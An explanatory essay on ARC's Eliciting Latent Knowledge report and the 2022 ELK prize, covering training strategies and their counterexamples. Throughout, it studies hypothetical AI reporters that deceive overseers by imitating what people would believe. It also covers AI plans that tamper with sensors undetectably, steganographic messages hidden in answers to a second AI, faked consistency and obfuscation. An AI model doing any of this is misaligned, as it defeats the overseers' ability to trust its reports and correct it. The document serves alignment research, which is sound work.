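Under the heading "So are we just stuck now?", the report answers "Not necessarily". People couldn't have found the new net by doing science, but once they have it they can study how it works. As an analogy, Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, a computer that can run it, and a program that turns the output into a video of us walking around. Discovering the rules of the simulation might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding ourselves in the running code might take only a few. The right match between the code and everyday life might be obvious once somebody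 found it. If so, people might be able to write a loss function that rewards that match.

For a worst-case solution, ARC needed to say how people would recognise the right match in any net the breaker might propose, but it couldn't. If training searched only for a match that gave believable answers, it might find the human simulator again.

### Ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues called the remaining problem ontology identification. It is the special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model, that model corresponds in some way to the human's model, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence.

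The problem was several years old, and ARC gave much of the credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. An older reference article, *ontology identification*, explores the problem using an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to maximise the number of diamonds. It goes through specific ways of building the agent and describes the expected difficulties with each, much as a builder and breaker would. The goal in earlier discussions was often a translation good enough to handle strange futures and borderline cases, but ARC only wanted correct answers to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

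An appendix to the ELK report makes the problem precise using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor tracks possible histories of every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects. One kind of object, labelled D, has five live cells and moves diagonally.

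Suppose somebody asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which the right pattern of cells appears there. The human simulator works out the counts that people would see, and then which objects they would infer from those counts. If some other arrangement of cells produced the same counts as a D, people would believe they were seeing a D and the human simulator would report a D too, while the direct translator would answer correctly. In this world, a programmer could write out both reporters in full.

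Christiano and colleagues found physics useful for making up simple examples, but they doubted that real AI systems would differ from people in this way. With physical mismatches, ordinary science might also keep up, and the right translation might be relatively easy to pick out. Alternatively, an AI might reason at a higher level than people do, for example by forecasting the course of a society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. The group worried most about messy mismatches that people would have no words for. When they looked inside the large language models of 2021, they could recognise some of the structures and computations but could not make sense of many others.

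For the four data strategies, the ELK report let the builder assume perfect labels, honest assistants, and a version of imitative generalization without technical faults. This narrowed the problem, because even with these assumptions people had no way to label facts about diamonds. A researcher can therefore study the translation problem without first solving debate or amplification. The report didn't claim that solving the translation problem would solve the rest of ELK. A predictor might also contain processes that learn or plan for themselves, and the authors couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50% of the remaining difficulty or only 5%.

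### Would any data be enough?

Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough in the worst case, and that training would also need a regularizer (a penalty that favours one kind of model over others that fit the data equally well) or some other built-in preference for the direct translator. The failure of four families of strategy doesn't establish this, since a fifth might work.

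But the report also argues more generally that the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", because people did produce them. A reporter that imitates the labelling procedure will match every label, even if the builder improves the procedure. The direct translator can do no better than match them all too, so the labels can't favour it unless imitation becomes too difficult. Imitation is harmless only if the procedure gives the right answer in every case that matters.

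This argument also counters several proposals that aren't in the report. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center considers installing extra cameras, microphones and seismographs. The predictor doesn't have to forecast their readings during training, but people see the readings before they label a case. A bad reporter could forecast those readings too, and answer as a person who had seen everything would. It might detect the extra sensors, or infer their positions from the owner's past behavior. If it was uncertain whether a sensor existed, it could include the forecast reading anyway.

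Another idea is to train on judgements from increasingly careful evaluators. H(*n*) is the judgement of the *n*th evaluator in a series that eventually reaches the truth. The builder trains on H(1) to H(*N*) and hopes that the reporter will continue the series to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that training could produce a reporter that imitates H(*M*) for some *M* larger than *N*. This reporter would be better than any evaluator in the data, but would still miss whatever tampering H(*M*) misses.

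In a simulated world, the programmer knows where the diamond is, so the labels can come from the truth instead of a person's judgement, and a human simulator would get some of them wrong. ARC replied that nobody could build a wide enough range of realistic simulations, and that a predictor trained only on simulations wouldn't be competitive. If trainers used real data as well, the reporter might translate honestly in the simulations and imitate people everywhere else. That failure is plausible, but it depends on how expensive realistic simulations are and how differently a model treats them from the real world. Both are empirical matters and could change. ARC's conclusion about simulated data is therefore a reasonable bet, but the general argument doesn't establish it.

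The general argument also can't rest only on the existence of a bad rule that fits the training data, because any finite set of examples fits many rules that disagree about new cases, and machine learning still often finds the right one. ARC relied on this when it didn't count a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, and then says "banana", because it expected ordinary regularization to rule that reporter out. Its claim was therefore that the usual biases built into training might not rule out the human simulator. This is more plausible than the banana case, because imitating the labeller is a coherent way to answer every question. But the ELK report included no measurements of which reporter training tends to produce.

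A later post, *implications of automated ontology identification*, tried to show that no algorithm could produce a reliable reporter from a limited set of easy cases. Suppose an algorithm could produce a reporter that says "yes" only when the true answer is yes, and that settles at least one new case. Its user could add that case to the data, rerun the algorithm, and repeat. Eventually, it seems, the reporter would answer every question, including those that depend on human values absent from the data.

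In the comments, one of the post's authors gave the example of robotic surgery that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. The dog looks healthy, but its molecules have the wrong handedness to digest any food on Earth, so it starves. If someone who had never heard of molecular handedness labelled many healthy dogs, nothing in those labels would show that reflecting a dog is fatal while moving or rotating it is harmless. The author nevertheless said that they "came up short of a formal impossibility result".

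Another commenter showed that endless improvement need not produce a reporter that knows everything. Suppose a classifier handles short articles and is improved with one rule, which is to delete the blank space at the end of a longer article, if there is one, and try again. Each repetition settles new cases, and the process can go on forever, but the classifier only learns to ignore blank spaces at the end and never learns to handle other long articles.

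The same commenter suggested a more direct proof. Two worlds could have identical labels on the easy cases but different right answers on some hard case, so no algorithm given only the labels could be guaranteed to get the hard case right. The author replied that the same argument would show that a classifier can't learn to tell cats from dogs. The reply shows why an argument from ambiguous data can't settle what training will do, though it doesn't make either reporter more likely.

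The case against relying on data is therefore strong for a builder who wants a guarantee, but it is much weaker as an argument that better data won't help. Christiano and colleagues would use better data themselves if they were given a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train a varied collection of reporters, some on a small amount of extremely careful data and others on cases designed to be as hard as possible for a bad reporter. They would withhold some of the data from the predictor so that it couldn't infer with certainty what the evaluators knew, and push debate and amplification as far as they could. If any reporter indicated tampering, they would treat the plan as dangerous, even if all the others indicated that the diamond was safe. They thought that this approach, combined with several regularizers, could plausibly work in practice for ontology identification.

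## The ELK report, December 2021: penalties on bad reporters

If labels can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator, training has to use something besides their answers. Christiano and colleagues tried penalising the human simulator for properties such as how many parameters it needs, how long it runs and which parts of the predictor it reads. They found a counterexample to every penalty, but thought that each one narrowed the range of cases in which training would prefer the human simulator.

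The strategies share one form. Training minimises

question-answering loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts (ARC's sample code uses 0.1). With perfect labels, both reporters have the same question-answering loss, so training picks the one with the smaller penalty, whatever the value of λ. If some labels are wrong, λ does matter, because mistakes favour the human simulator. The direct translator then wins only if

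λ × (simulator's penalty − translator's penalty) > the translator's extra loss from wrong labels.

A penalty that works on perfect data therefore also tolerates some mistakes. This is one reason ARC looked for a good penalty before worrying about label quality.

### Complexity

A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, including every concept and how they relate. A direct translator only needs a way to find each human concept in the predictor's net, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. Trainers could apply such a penalty by keeping the parameters small or by stopping training early. But ARC expected the same counterexample to defeat nearly every version of this penalty.

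The builder can widen the gap by training a reporter to answer a single question. The translator then needs only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs its whole model of human thought. Even one trustworthy reporter of this kind would be useful, because trainers could require a more general reporter to give the same answers to that question.

The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The simulator's complexity stays the same because it depends only on the human net, but the translator now has to cover a larger gap between the predictor's concepts and the human's. ARC's example is a predictor that models the world in terms of physics and a reporter that has to report how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, finding the people may be fairly simple. If it represents molecules, the translator also has to specify which arrangements of molecules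 make up a body. Representing atoms or fields adds further layers to the translation.

Suppose the human simulator always takes 10,000 units to describe, and the direct translator takes 2,000 units plus 3,000 for each layer of abstraction. The penalty would start to favour the human simulator, the wrong reporter, at three layers, where the direct translator takes 11,000 units.

| Predictor thinks in terms of | Layers | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training prefers |
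|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Direct translator |
| Molecules | 2 | 8,000 | 10,000 | Direct translator |
| Atoms | 3 | 11,000 | 10,000 | Human simulator |
| Fields | 4 | 14,000 | 10,000 | Human simulator |

The two are equal when 2,000 + 3,000*n* = 10,000, or at about 2.7 layers, so the wrong reporter has the smaller penalty from the third layer on. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies both penalties, but narrowing the question does. If the description of a translator that only counts people is a tenth as long, its length is 200 + 300*n*, which stays below 10,000 until the 33rd layer.

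Christiano and colleagues concede that their example of endless layers of physics is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. They rely on other kinds of mismatch to make translation more complicated, and they thought translation might already be quite complicated for the neural networks of 2021.

Their Game of Life world gives a similar result. The translator has to store the pattern of cells behind each familiar object, so its length grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The human's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. If the objects contain enough cells, storing their patterns takes a longer description than modelling the human.

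### Computation time

The human simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one question, while the direct translator might only have to look up the answer. The builder can therefore penalise the time a reporter takes.

A very large predictor poses an apparent problem for this penalty too. If its net has 10<sup>13</sup> nodes, answering almost any question may mean reading a great many of them. But the translator can reuse the results of inference the predictor has already done in that net, and a larger predictor has done more work that can be reused.

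In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's announcement of the contest that followed, a reader asked whether this reuse would also reduce the translator's complexity. The reuse probably wouldn't reduce it much further, because the translator can already read the predictor's results without penalty. The complexity penalty counts only the instructions the translator needs to interpret those results.

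The breaker now needs a world in which inference in the human net is fairly easy. It can't always be easy, since some real-world problems, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, are hard. But the simulator only has to do well on the training questions, and the direct translator could also fail on an encrypted message. For the penalty to work, the builder needs questions that the translator can answer quickly from the predictor's results but that take the simulator a long calculation. The builder also has to show that the simulator has no shortcut for answering them.

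Christiano and colleagues wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than all their previous ones. They couldn't rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage, and left the idea for further research. They would also have been happy with a partial success, in which the best-scoring reporter sometimes answers dishonestly but contains a direct translator. They thought this would address the hardest part of the problem.

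### Dependence on downstream variables

The predictor computes the video last, after computing what will happen to the diamond, so a reporter that waits for the video is suspicious. ARC's next penalty lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations (the intermediate values in its computation) to read. The penalty grows with the total computation needed to produce those activations and with the reporter's own computation. If the reporter's own computation didn't count, it would get the lowest penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing all of the predictor's work.

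Suppose a robber steals the diamond in the third minute of an hour-long video and puts up a fake screen, which rips in the fiftieth minute. If the predictor works through events in order, the direct translator can stop at the third minute and report the theft. The human simulator has to continue to the fiftieth, because its answer depends on whether a viewer will see the screen rip.

In the counterexample, the robber first tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. At the time of the tampering, the predictor may not yet have computed whether there will be a theft, but it can already predict that people will think the diamond is safe.

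A reporter can then save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training data without causing wrong answers there, training may favour it. Later, the reporter will use it to declare the diamond safe while the robber is still deciding. The vault's own AI could tamper in the same way, and its search might select this kind of tampering because the reporter fails to report it.

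Another commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* thought the counterexample needed tampering in the training data, and offered a version that didn't. They argued that alignment would be much easier if keeping tampering out of that data were enough. ARC's counterexample is less general if it needs tampering, but its underlying point, that a belief can be predictable before the truth is, doesn't depend on it.

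Several contest entrants proposed other ways to limit which activations a reporter reads. The Alignment Research Center found that almost exactly the same counterexample applied to the proposals that still let the reporter choose activations case by case.

### Working with many predictors

A direct translator resembles a dictionary for one particular language. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th node equals its 187th, which would produce gibberish with a predictor whose nodes mean something else. The human simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. ARC therefore proposed a penalty based on

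log(number of predictors the reporter works with),

where a reporter "works" with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person, given the predicted video.

Nobody can count all possible predictors, so the algorithm searches for a simple predictor that works with the same reporter. Leaving out the terms for inconsistency, the total penalty is

reporter's complexity + (real predictor's complexity − simplest alternative's complexity).

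The idea is that a long translator can make up for some of its length by describing part of the predictor. Its parameters are instructions for finding human concepts in the predictor, and to someone who already knows the human net, those instructions also reveal a good deal about the predictor.

In the invented example, the predictor that thinks in fields needs a translator of 14,000 units. Suppose the predictor itself takes 50,000 units, and the simplest alternative that works with the translator takes 45,000. The human simulator is less particular and works with a predictor of only 20,000. The penalties are

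translator: 14,000 + (50,000 − 45,000) = 19,000

simulator: 10,000 + (50,000 − 20,000) = 40,000.

The translator now wins in a case where the complexity penalty alone chose the simulator.

The breaker's new bad reporter memorises the real predictor. Before each answer, it checks part of the predictor and gives a nonsensical answer if that part doesn't match. This reporter works with only one predictor and takes little extra time. But it has to store 50,000 units of information about the predictor as well as its 10,000 units about people, so it still loses.

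The breaker therefore chooses a predictor with a short description and a huge net. For example, a few rules govern any number of cells in the Game of Life. If the predictor can be described in only 2,000 units, the bad reporter's penalty is 12,000 units, which is lower than the translator's 14,000. An ordinary human simulator would do at least as well, because the difference in brackets can't exceed 2,000.

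The question "isn't completely settled", according to a footnote. A good predictor needs to know the world's starting conditions as well as its rules, and those conditions include everything the predictor knows about human psychology. That knowledge can't fit into a very short description unless the predictor derives people from something simpler, such as a simulation of evolution. Christiano and colleagues expected both reporters to be equally good at compressing the part of the predictor that describes people, so the comparison would depend on everything else. This is plausible, but they didn't prove it.

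The algorithm also has practical problems. Unless trainers also check whether a predictor's probabilities are reasonable, the search might select one that is certain nothing interesting will ever happen, because such a predictor is simple and produces plausible answers. A reporter could also lower its penalty by making the search for an alternative predictor too difficult to complete.

### Inconsistency across inputs

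A reporter's answers can each look reasonable but seem strange when compared. Suppose two plans involve tampering through almost the same actions and produce almost the same video, but the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case may be simulating a person.

ARC also gives an example based on correlations. An action, X, looks harmless but repeatedly accesses one location in the vault's computer memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera. The predictor correctly puts the chance that tampering follows X at 49%, while people put it at 1%. Both put the chance that the vault stops the robber at 1%. The diamond looks safe if the vault stops the robber or if there is tampering, so the predictor's probability that it will look safe is about 50%, while people's is about 2%.

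The human simulator takes the predictor's 50% and explains it as a person would. Since people think tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, it gives each a probability of about 25%. Either is enough to explain the video, so the simulator rarely reports both. Across many cases, it says the diamond is safe about 25% of the time, but only 1% of the time when it also reports tampering. The direct translator says the diamond is safe 1% of the time, both overall and when it reports tampering. Trainers could therefore penalise the simulator for the strange negative correlation between its reports of safety and tampering.

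Christiano and colleagues claim in a footnote that the simulator will always show a stronger negative correlation than the honest translator when the predictor gives a safe-looking diamond a higher probability than people do. A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* doubted this, because the simulator's answers don't depend on how the predictor relates the two events. The doubt seems justified. Suppose the predictor gives tampering and a successful defence a 25% probability each, and no probability to both happening together. The diamond still has a 50% chance of looking safe, so the simulator's answers stay the same. The honest translator now shows a slightly stronger negative correlation than the simulator, so the check would penalise the honest translator.

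More generally, ARC hoped that consistency would be hard to fake. If trainers compare random sets of inputs, a reporter can't predict which other answers its current answer will have to fit. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions powerful provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two provers who can't communicate have to keep their answers consistent without knowing what the verifier has asked the other, and in general they can't do this even with exponential time. With two provers, honesty is therefore the best strategy for a much wider range of problems, and ARC hoped that it might likewise become the easiest strategy for a reporter.

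The breaker responds with a reporter that plays the "look consistent game". It starts with the human simulator's answers, finds correlations the trainers would consider suspicious, and adjusts the answers to push those correlations the other way. This reporter may even appear more consistent than the direct translator.

To determine which way to push, this reporter must identify where people's beliefs are wrong, which seems to require running the enormous predictor several times. ARC's workaround is a third model, between the human's and the predictor's in size. If the human net has size *N*, the third model might have size 2*N* and the predictor 10<sup>12</sup>*N*. If compute is proportional to size, a million runs of the third model would take 1/500,000 as much compute as one run of the predictor. But the breaker is assuming that such a model exists, that it finds enough of the human's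 mistakes, and that the reporter can obtain it with little compute, none of which follows from the predictor being large.

Christiano and colleagues suspected that there is always some way to cheat. Otherwise, consistency checks alone would establish the truth, but people also seem to need a preference for simple explanations to choose among consistent stories. They called their case against this strategy "very far from watertight" and thought some consistency check might well give the direct translator a large computational advantage.

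### What still looked promising

Christiano and colleagues at first expected the main obstacle to be designing even one loss function that would favour the direct translator. By the end of the report, they had several penalties that could handle the simplest version of the human simulator, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones.

They were particularly optimistic about combining the penalties on computation time and downstream variables with consistency checks. They thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that improved versions would force a typical bad reporter to use direct translation together with various shortcuts. The reporter that looks for arguments about either the diamond or people's beliefs has this structure. Researchers might be able to use imitative generalization to learn the translator and the shortcuts separately,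 in a form people could use, and then drop the shortcuts when they wanted honest answers.

Penalising reporters that work with many predictors seemed promising when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which the ELK report suggests is the typical case. For simple predictors, the report also considers compressing the reporter. The reporter could record that diamonds are rare, hard, sparkly and found in the Earth's mantle, instead of how to recognise one, and then search the predictor for something that fits. The search would still need to exclude the human simulator, and the report leaves open whether there is a simple way to do this.

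Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about an approach that asks *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor represents a world in which diamonds tend to stay where they are, while the simulator's are consistent because it searches for consistent stories. They admitted that they couldn't yet say what a "reason" is or exactly what to do with one. The Alignment Research Center returned to this question in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which looks for explanations of a model's behaviour in its weights and the kinds of input it receives.

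### Nine features in one world

Five separate counterexamples don't rule out a combination of penalties. In the invented example with three layers, the complexity penalty favours the human simulator by 1,000 units. If inference in the human net happened to be hard in that world, a penalty on time might favour the translator by 5,000. Adding the two would then select the translator, even though each penalty fails in some world of its own. The breaker needs one world in which the bad reporter wins on every penalty, because it would then also win on

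*w*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*P*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>5</sub>*P*<sub>5</sub>

for any positive weights *w*.

The contest rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* brought the counterexamples together in this way. A new proposal had to work in a world with all nine of these features, or show that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other:

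1. The mismatch between the two nets can be arbitrarily severe, so the direct translation can be very complex to specify.
2. The human net is simpler than the predictor's, by an arbitrarily large margin.
3. The predictor's net is arbitrarily large, and each human concept depends on a sizeable fraction of it, so translation takes arbitrarily much computation.
4. The human simulator can easily do inference well enough to match the translator's answers, and people can't think of questions that make this hard.
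5. A reporter can sometimes predict what people will believe before it knows the truth.
6. The predictor's net has a short description, simpler than the human net by an arbitrarily large margin.
7. Some plans involve tampering that the predictor foresees but that looks innocent to people.
8. After the tampering, there may be no further actions that would reveal it.
9. Some undetectable tampering has nothing recognisable in common with detectable tampering, and its early steps can't be used to tamper detectably.

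The features about undetectable tampering are mostly responses to proposals made outside the report. One proposal was to detect hidden tampering by its similarity to visible tampering. The Alignment Research Center replied with the counterexample of an AI that first commits to its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts power to its motors if it departs from them. Changing action 34,279 to make the tampering visible would stop the AI, so no similar plan produces visible tampering.

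The combined list makes it clearer that a builder can't answer one counterexample by assuming a small predictor and the next by assuming a large one. The Alignment Research Center also advised anyone proposing a penalty to work through at least one concrete case with all the features and confirm that the penalty favours the direct translator. It warned that breakers would often assume the model chooses its answers to minimise the training loss, as the reporter in the "look consistent game" does. The builder would then have to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the strategy works even if it does.

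Under the fourth feature, *people* can't think of questions that require hard inference, but the contest rules allow that the designer of a training strategy might find a trick for generating them. This leaves the builder a possible response and preserves the doubt in the original counterexample about computation time.

Combining the features is risky because there may be no possible world that has all of them. Christiano's earlier story about a model made of atoms had seemed plausible until he noticed that the model would have to simulate its own computer. A similar problem could be harder to notice in a list of nine features taken from different stories. The second and sixth features, for example, look contradictory because together they require each net to be far simpler than the other. Both can be true if the predictor's net is enormous when written out in full but has a short description,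 as a large Game of Life grid does.

People are harder to include in the predictor's short description. If that description has to cover everything the predictor knows about the people it is watching, it may not be simpler than the human net. ARC replies that both reporters compress the human part equally well. This helps the breaker in the comparison between reporters, but it doesn't show that a predictor with the sixth feature could exist.

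The short description is also in tension with the complex translation. Suppose a short rule could pick out the right translation for any pair of nets. "Apply this rule to these two nets" would then be a fairly short description of the translator, since the human net has a fixed size and the predictor's description is even shorter. The combined world therefore requires either that no such rule exists, or that the penalty counts the length of the written-out translation rather than the instructions for finding it. The second possibility is realistic, because a neural network may have to store a translation that would take too much computation to find each time. But a builder who found the rule could do more than object to the list, since the rule would also give researchers a way to recognise the direct translator.

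Even if the world is possible, the breaker still has to describe one bad reporter that beats the direct translator in it. The counterexamples use different bad reporters. Memorising the predictor helps a reporter avoid the penalty for working with many predictors, but it adds complexity, and faking consistent correlations takes computation time. A reporter that did both might be penalised more than the direct translator under some mixture of penalties. The nine features describe only the world, so the breaker would have to add up that reporter's penalties separately for each new proposal.

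## The ELK prize, January to March 2022

In January 2022, ARC invited anyone to play the builder against its nine-feature world and offered money for any training strategy that survived every counterexample it had published. The contest is the closest thing to an experiment on lists of broken proposals, because many people received the same list and had a few weeks to find a strategy that the known counterexamples didn't break.

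### The rules

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) promised $5,000 for a strategy that could be defeated only by adding something new to the test case, even if the strategy didn't solve ELK. The top prize of $50,000 was for a strategy that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break. ARC would pay amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, and for proposals that came with a new counterexample or made the problem clearer.

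The list of counterexamples could grow during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could post the idea and a counterexample in the comments, and every later entry had to deal with that counterexample too. Before the contest opened, ARC had already paid four people a total of $11,000 for earlier proposals ($5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit) and added the relevant counterexamples to the list.

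ARC also told entrants that it was most interested in penalties that depended on the structure of the model, and that it would hold proposals that only penalised behaviour to a higher standard. It thought the most plausible surprise would be a loss that was computationally hard to cheat, probably because the AI itself helped compute it. Entrants could email a rough outline and get a short verdict, such as "This definitely doesn't qualify."

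### The numbers

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers proposals submitted before 14 January. ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. It reported eight winners, or 32% of the entrants, but named only seven. Holden Karnofsky may be the eighth. His proposals would have earned $15,000, but he sat on ARC's board and couldn't accept the money.

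By the deadline in mid-February, the Alignment Research Center had received 197 proposals, so about 85% of them came in after the first round.

| Outcome | Number | Share of 197 proposals | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of $5,000–20,000 | 32 | 16% | $250,000 |
| Honorable mention of $1,000 | 24 | 12% | $24,000 |
| No award | 141 | 72% | – |

The shares are approximate because ARC sometimes gave one person a single award for several proposals. The average prize was about $7,800. Nobody won more than $20,000, so ARC evidently thought no entry deserved the top prize, although it said several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen before.

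### Nine families of proposals

ARC grouped the main proposals into families by the counterexamples they faced. The number after "prize" is how many winning entries ARC listed in each family.

| Strategy | Counterexample | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses the state as a random seed and describes a random world that fits the video | Honorable mention |
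| Penalise a reporter that another model could use to predict what people will believe | Training finds a human simulator so scrambled that no other model can make use of it | Honorable mention |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | The reporter hides messages to the second AI in its answers | Prize (16) |
| Penalise answers that change sharply when the predictor's state barely changes | A tiny change in the state can stand for a large change in the world, so honest answers change sharply too | Prize (1) |
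| Limit which parts of the predictor the reporter can read | Predicting what people will believe can take fewer parts than finding out the truth | Prize (6) |
| Compress the predictor's state until it can answer questions but can't reveal what people will believe | The compressor runs a human simulator and stores its conclusions | Prize (2) |
| Use the reporter to change one fact inside the predictor, rerun it, and check that the new answers make sense | The reporter checks one spot for signs of such a change and invents answers to match | Prize (1) |
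| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor acquires a second, unrelated way of predicting, and simulating people is simpler than translating it | Prize (3) |
| Let the predictor hand some of its work to a model that reasons as people do | The predictor describes a made-up world that gets the model to do some other useful calculation | Prize section, but no winner listed |

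### From random answers to hidden messages

The largest family began as an attempt to repair the first one. Suppose the vault's camera shows the same footage on two nights, but on the second night a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. A human simulator gives the same answer on both nights because people would see the same thing, while a direct translator gives different answers. A builder might therefore reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict from the footage.

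A bad reporter can earn this reward by guessing. It uses some digits in the predictor's state as random numbers to choose among the worlds that people would consider possible. On one night it reports a safe diamond, and on another it reports a convincing fake, in about the proportions a person would expect. Its answers vary a lot, but they don't depend on what happened to the diamond.

The builder's next idea is to reward only useful variation. A second AI uses the reporter's answers to do some task, and the reporter is rewarded if the second AI does well. In the most common version, the task is to guess the predictor's activations. In others, it is to forecast future observations or defend the sensors. Random-looking answers shouldn't help much because, although they depend on the predictor's state, an AI with limited computing power may be unable to work out the state from them.

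Using a second AI rather than a person matters because some entrants proposed rewarding answers that help people predict future video, and this favours the human simulator. The human simulator already has access to the predicted video, and it describes a world that behaves as people expect and leads to that video. Its answers can therefore help people more than the truth would.

When the audience is an AI, the breaker uses steganography, which means hiding a message inside something innocent. The reporter could answer "The diamond is on the pedestal" or "On the pedestal there is a diamond". Both sentences mean the same thing to a person, but the choice between them can carry one bit of information about the predictor's state. Ten such choices can carry any one of 1,024 messages.

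The reporter can also use questions that people can't answer with confidence. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions of this kind and the true answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time. One honest answer then carries, on average,

−0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so if the questions are independent, 20 honest answers carry about 9.4 bits. If the reporter ignores the truth and uses "yes" and "no" as a code, the same 20 answers can carry 20 bits. The second AI can learn the code during training, and the reporter gets a higher reward for lying.

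ARC thought such channels were essentially always available. The breaker had added nothing substantial to the test case, so a proposal that failed this way got at most an honorable mention.

Better entries tried to close the channels by removing variation in wording or allowing only a small set of answers. They also required the answers to be consistent, so the reporter couldn't choose each one independently. For example, if it reports that a thief entered through the roof, its answers about the roof, the alarm and the footprints have to agree. Sending a coded message then requires much harder computation, because every message has to look like a coherent story.

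throwaway8238, a commenter who seems to have entered the contest without success, thought that repairs like these could never be complete. Even a reporter that answers one question with "yes" or "no" could send a message through how long it takes to reply. Trainers could block that channel by passing on only the answer, but the objection shows why a builder can't simply list the known channels and close each one.

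In the breaker's second counterexample, the reporter hides the message in its choice of story. It might describe what is happening on the far side of the moon, which can carry a code because it affects none of the other answers. The builder can forbid irrelevant questions, but if the camera might be showing false footage, people also can't tell from the video where the diamond is, who took it or how. The reporter could encode its message by choosing among the consistent combinations of these relevant facts. It could even use the answer to "Has anybody tampered with the camera?" as part of the code.

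ARC conceded that finding a suitable story might take too much computation in general. The breaker has to assume that finding one takes little computation, which ARC considered "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption". ARC therefore awarded prizes to proposals that forced the breaker to make this assumption.

The difference between $1,000 and at least $5,000 was thus how much the breaker had to assume. Both kinds of entry failed, and a short catalogue might mark both as "broken by steganography", which would hide the useful result. The first failure will affect almost any system that rewards one AI for being informative to another, but the second depends on how much computation it takes to hide a code in a consistent story, which researchers could investigate with actual models.

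### What the other counterexamples assume

Sam Marks, who won the largest award in the first round, was the only winner ARC listed for the strategy based on continuity. In ARC's example, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera to show it a film of the untouched room. The first attempt takes one second, and each later one takes half as long, so the ninth takes 1/256 of a second and the tenth 1/512. If the camera catches the first nine but the tenth fits between two frames, the direct translator reports ten thefts. The human simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, although almost nothing has changed between the last two attempts.

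A penalty on sudden changes would favour the translator here, but it requires a measure of how similar two situations are, and the obvious one is how close the predictor's activations are. A predictor might store its beliefs as sentences. Adding the word "not" would then barely change the activations but describe a very different world, so the translator would have to change its answer suddenly. The builder could ask for a predictor with smoother representations, but small changes in a ball's momentum can also abruptly change where it is a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of continuity that avoided such problems and still favoured the translator. The counterexample with sentences is quite convincing, because it needs only a predictor that stores some facts in something like language.

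Training a series of reporters resembles an optimistic view that ARC says is common among machine-learning researchers. In this view, if a system is honest early in training, staying honest should take only small updates, while becoming dishonest would take a large one. In the invented units from the example about complexity, a human simulator takes 10,000 units to describe. If adjusting an honest reporter to each slightly stronger predictor takes 500, training should keep adjusting that reporter and never switch to the human simulator.

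The breaker needs a predictor that learns something the old reporter can't help translate. For example, a predictor in the Game of Life might first track individual cells, then start tracking moving objects too and average the two forecasts. An honest reporter needs a complete translation of the new method, even if that method counts for only 1% of the forecast at first. If the translation takes 11,000 units, adding a human simulator for this part is simpler. The reporter then translates the cell-based method honestly but imitates people when the predictor uses the object-based one.

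A builder could hope that the predictor learns to convert between its two methods, since the reporter could use the same conversion. ARC replied that the predictor might improve its forecasts more by putting the same effort into the new method alone. Whether it would depends on how models acquire new abilities, which nobody in the contest had measured.

The counterexample to compression is less secure. The builder wants a short summary of the predictor's state that is enough to answer a set of questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. The breaker imagines a compressor that gives the shortest codes to the combinations of answers people would think most likely. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* calls this scheme "heroically perverse". For 30 yes-or-no questions, its simplest version would have to consider 2<sup>30</sup> combinations, or about a billion, and ARC said it wasn't clear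 that this was computationally feasible. ARC also said the builder's strategy "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". It expected the best practical compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

In the comments on its results, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also defended the counterexample to the second family of strategies. These strategies look for signs that a reporter contains a model of human beliefs, for example by training another model to extract one. ARC replied that a human simulator could be obfuscated, meaning deliberately scrambled so that it still works but nobody can adapt it to another purpose. Its extreme example was indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works.

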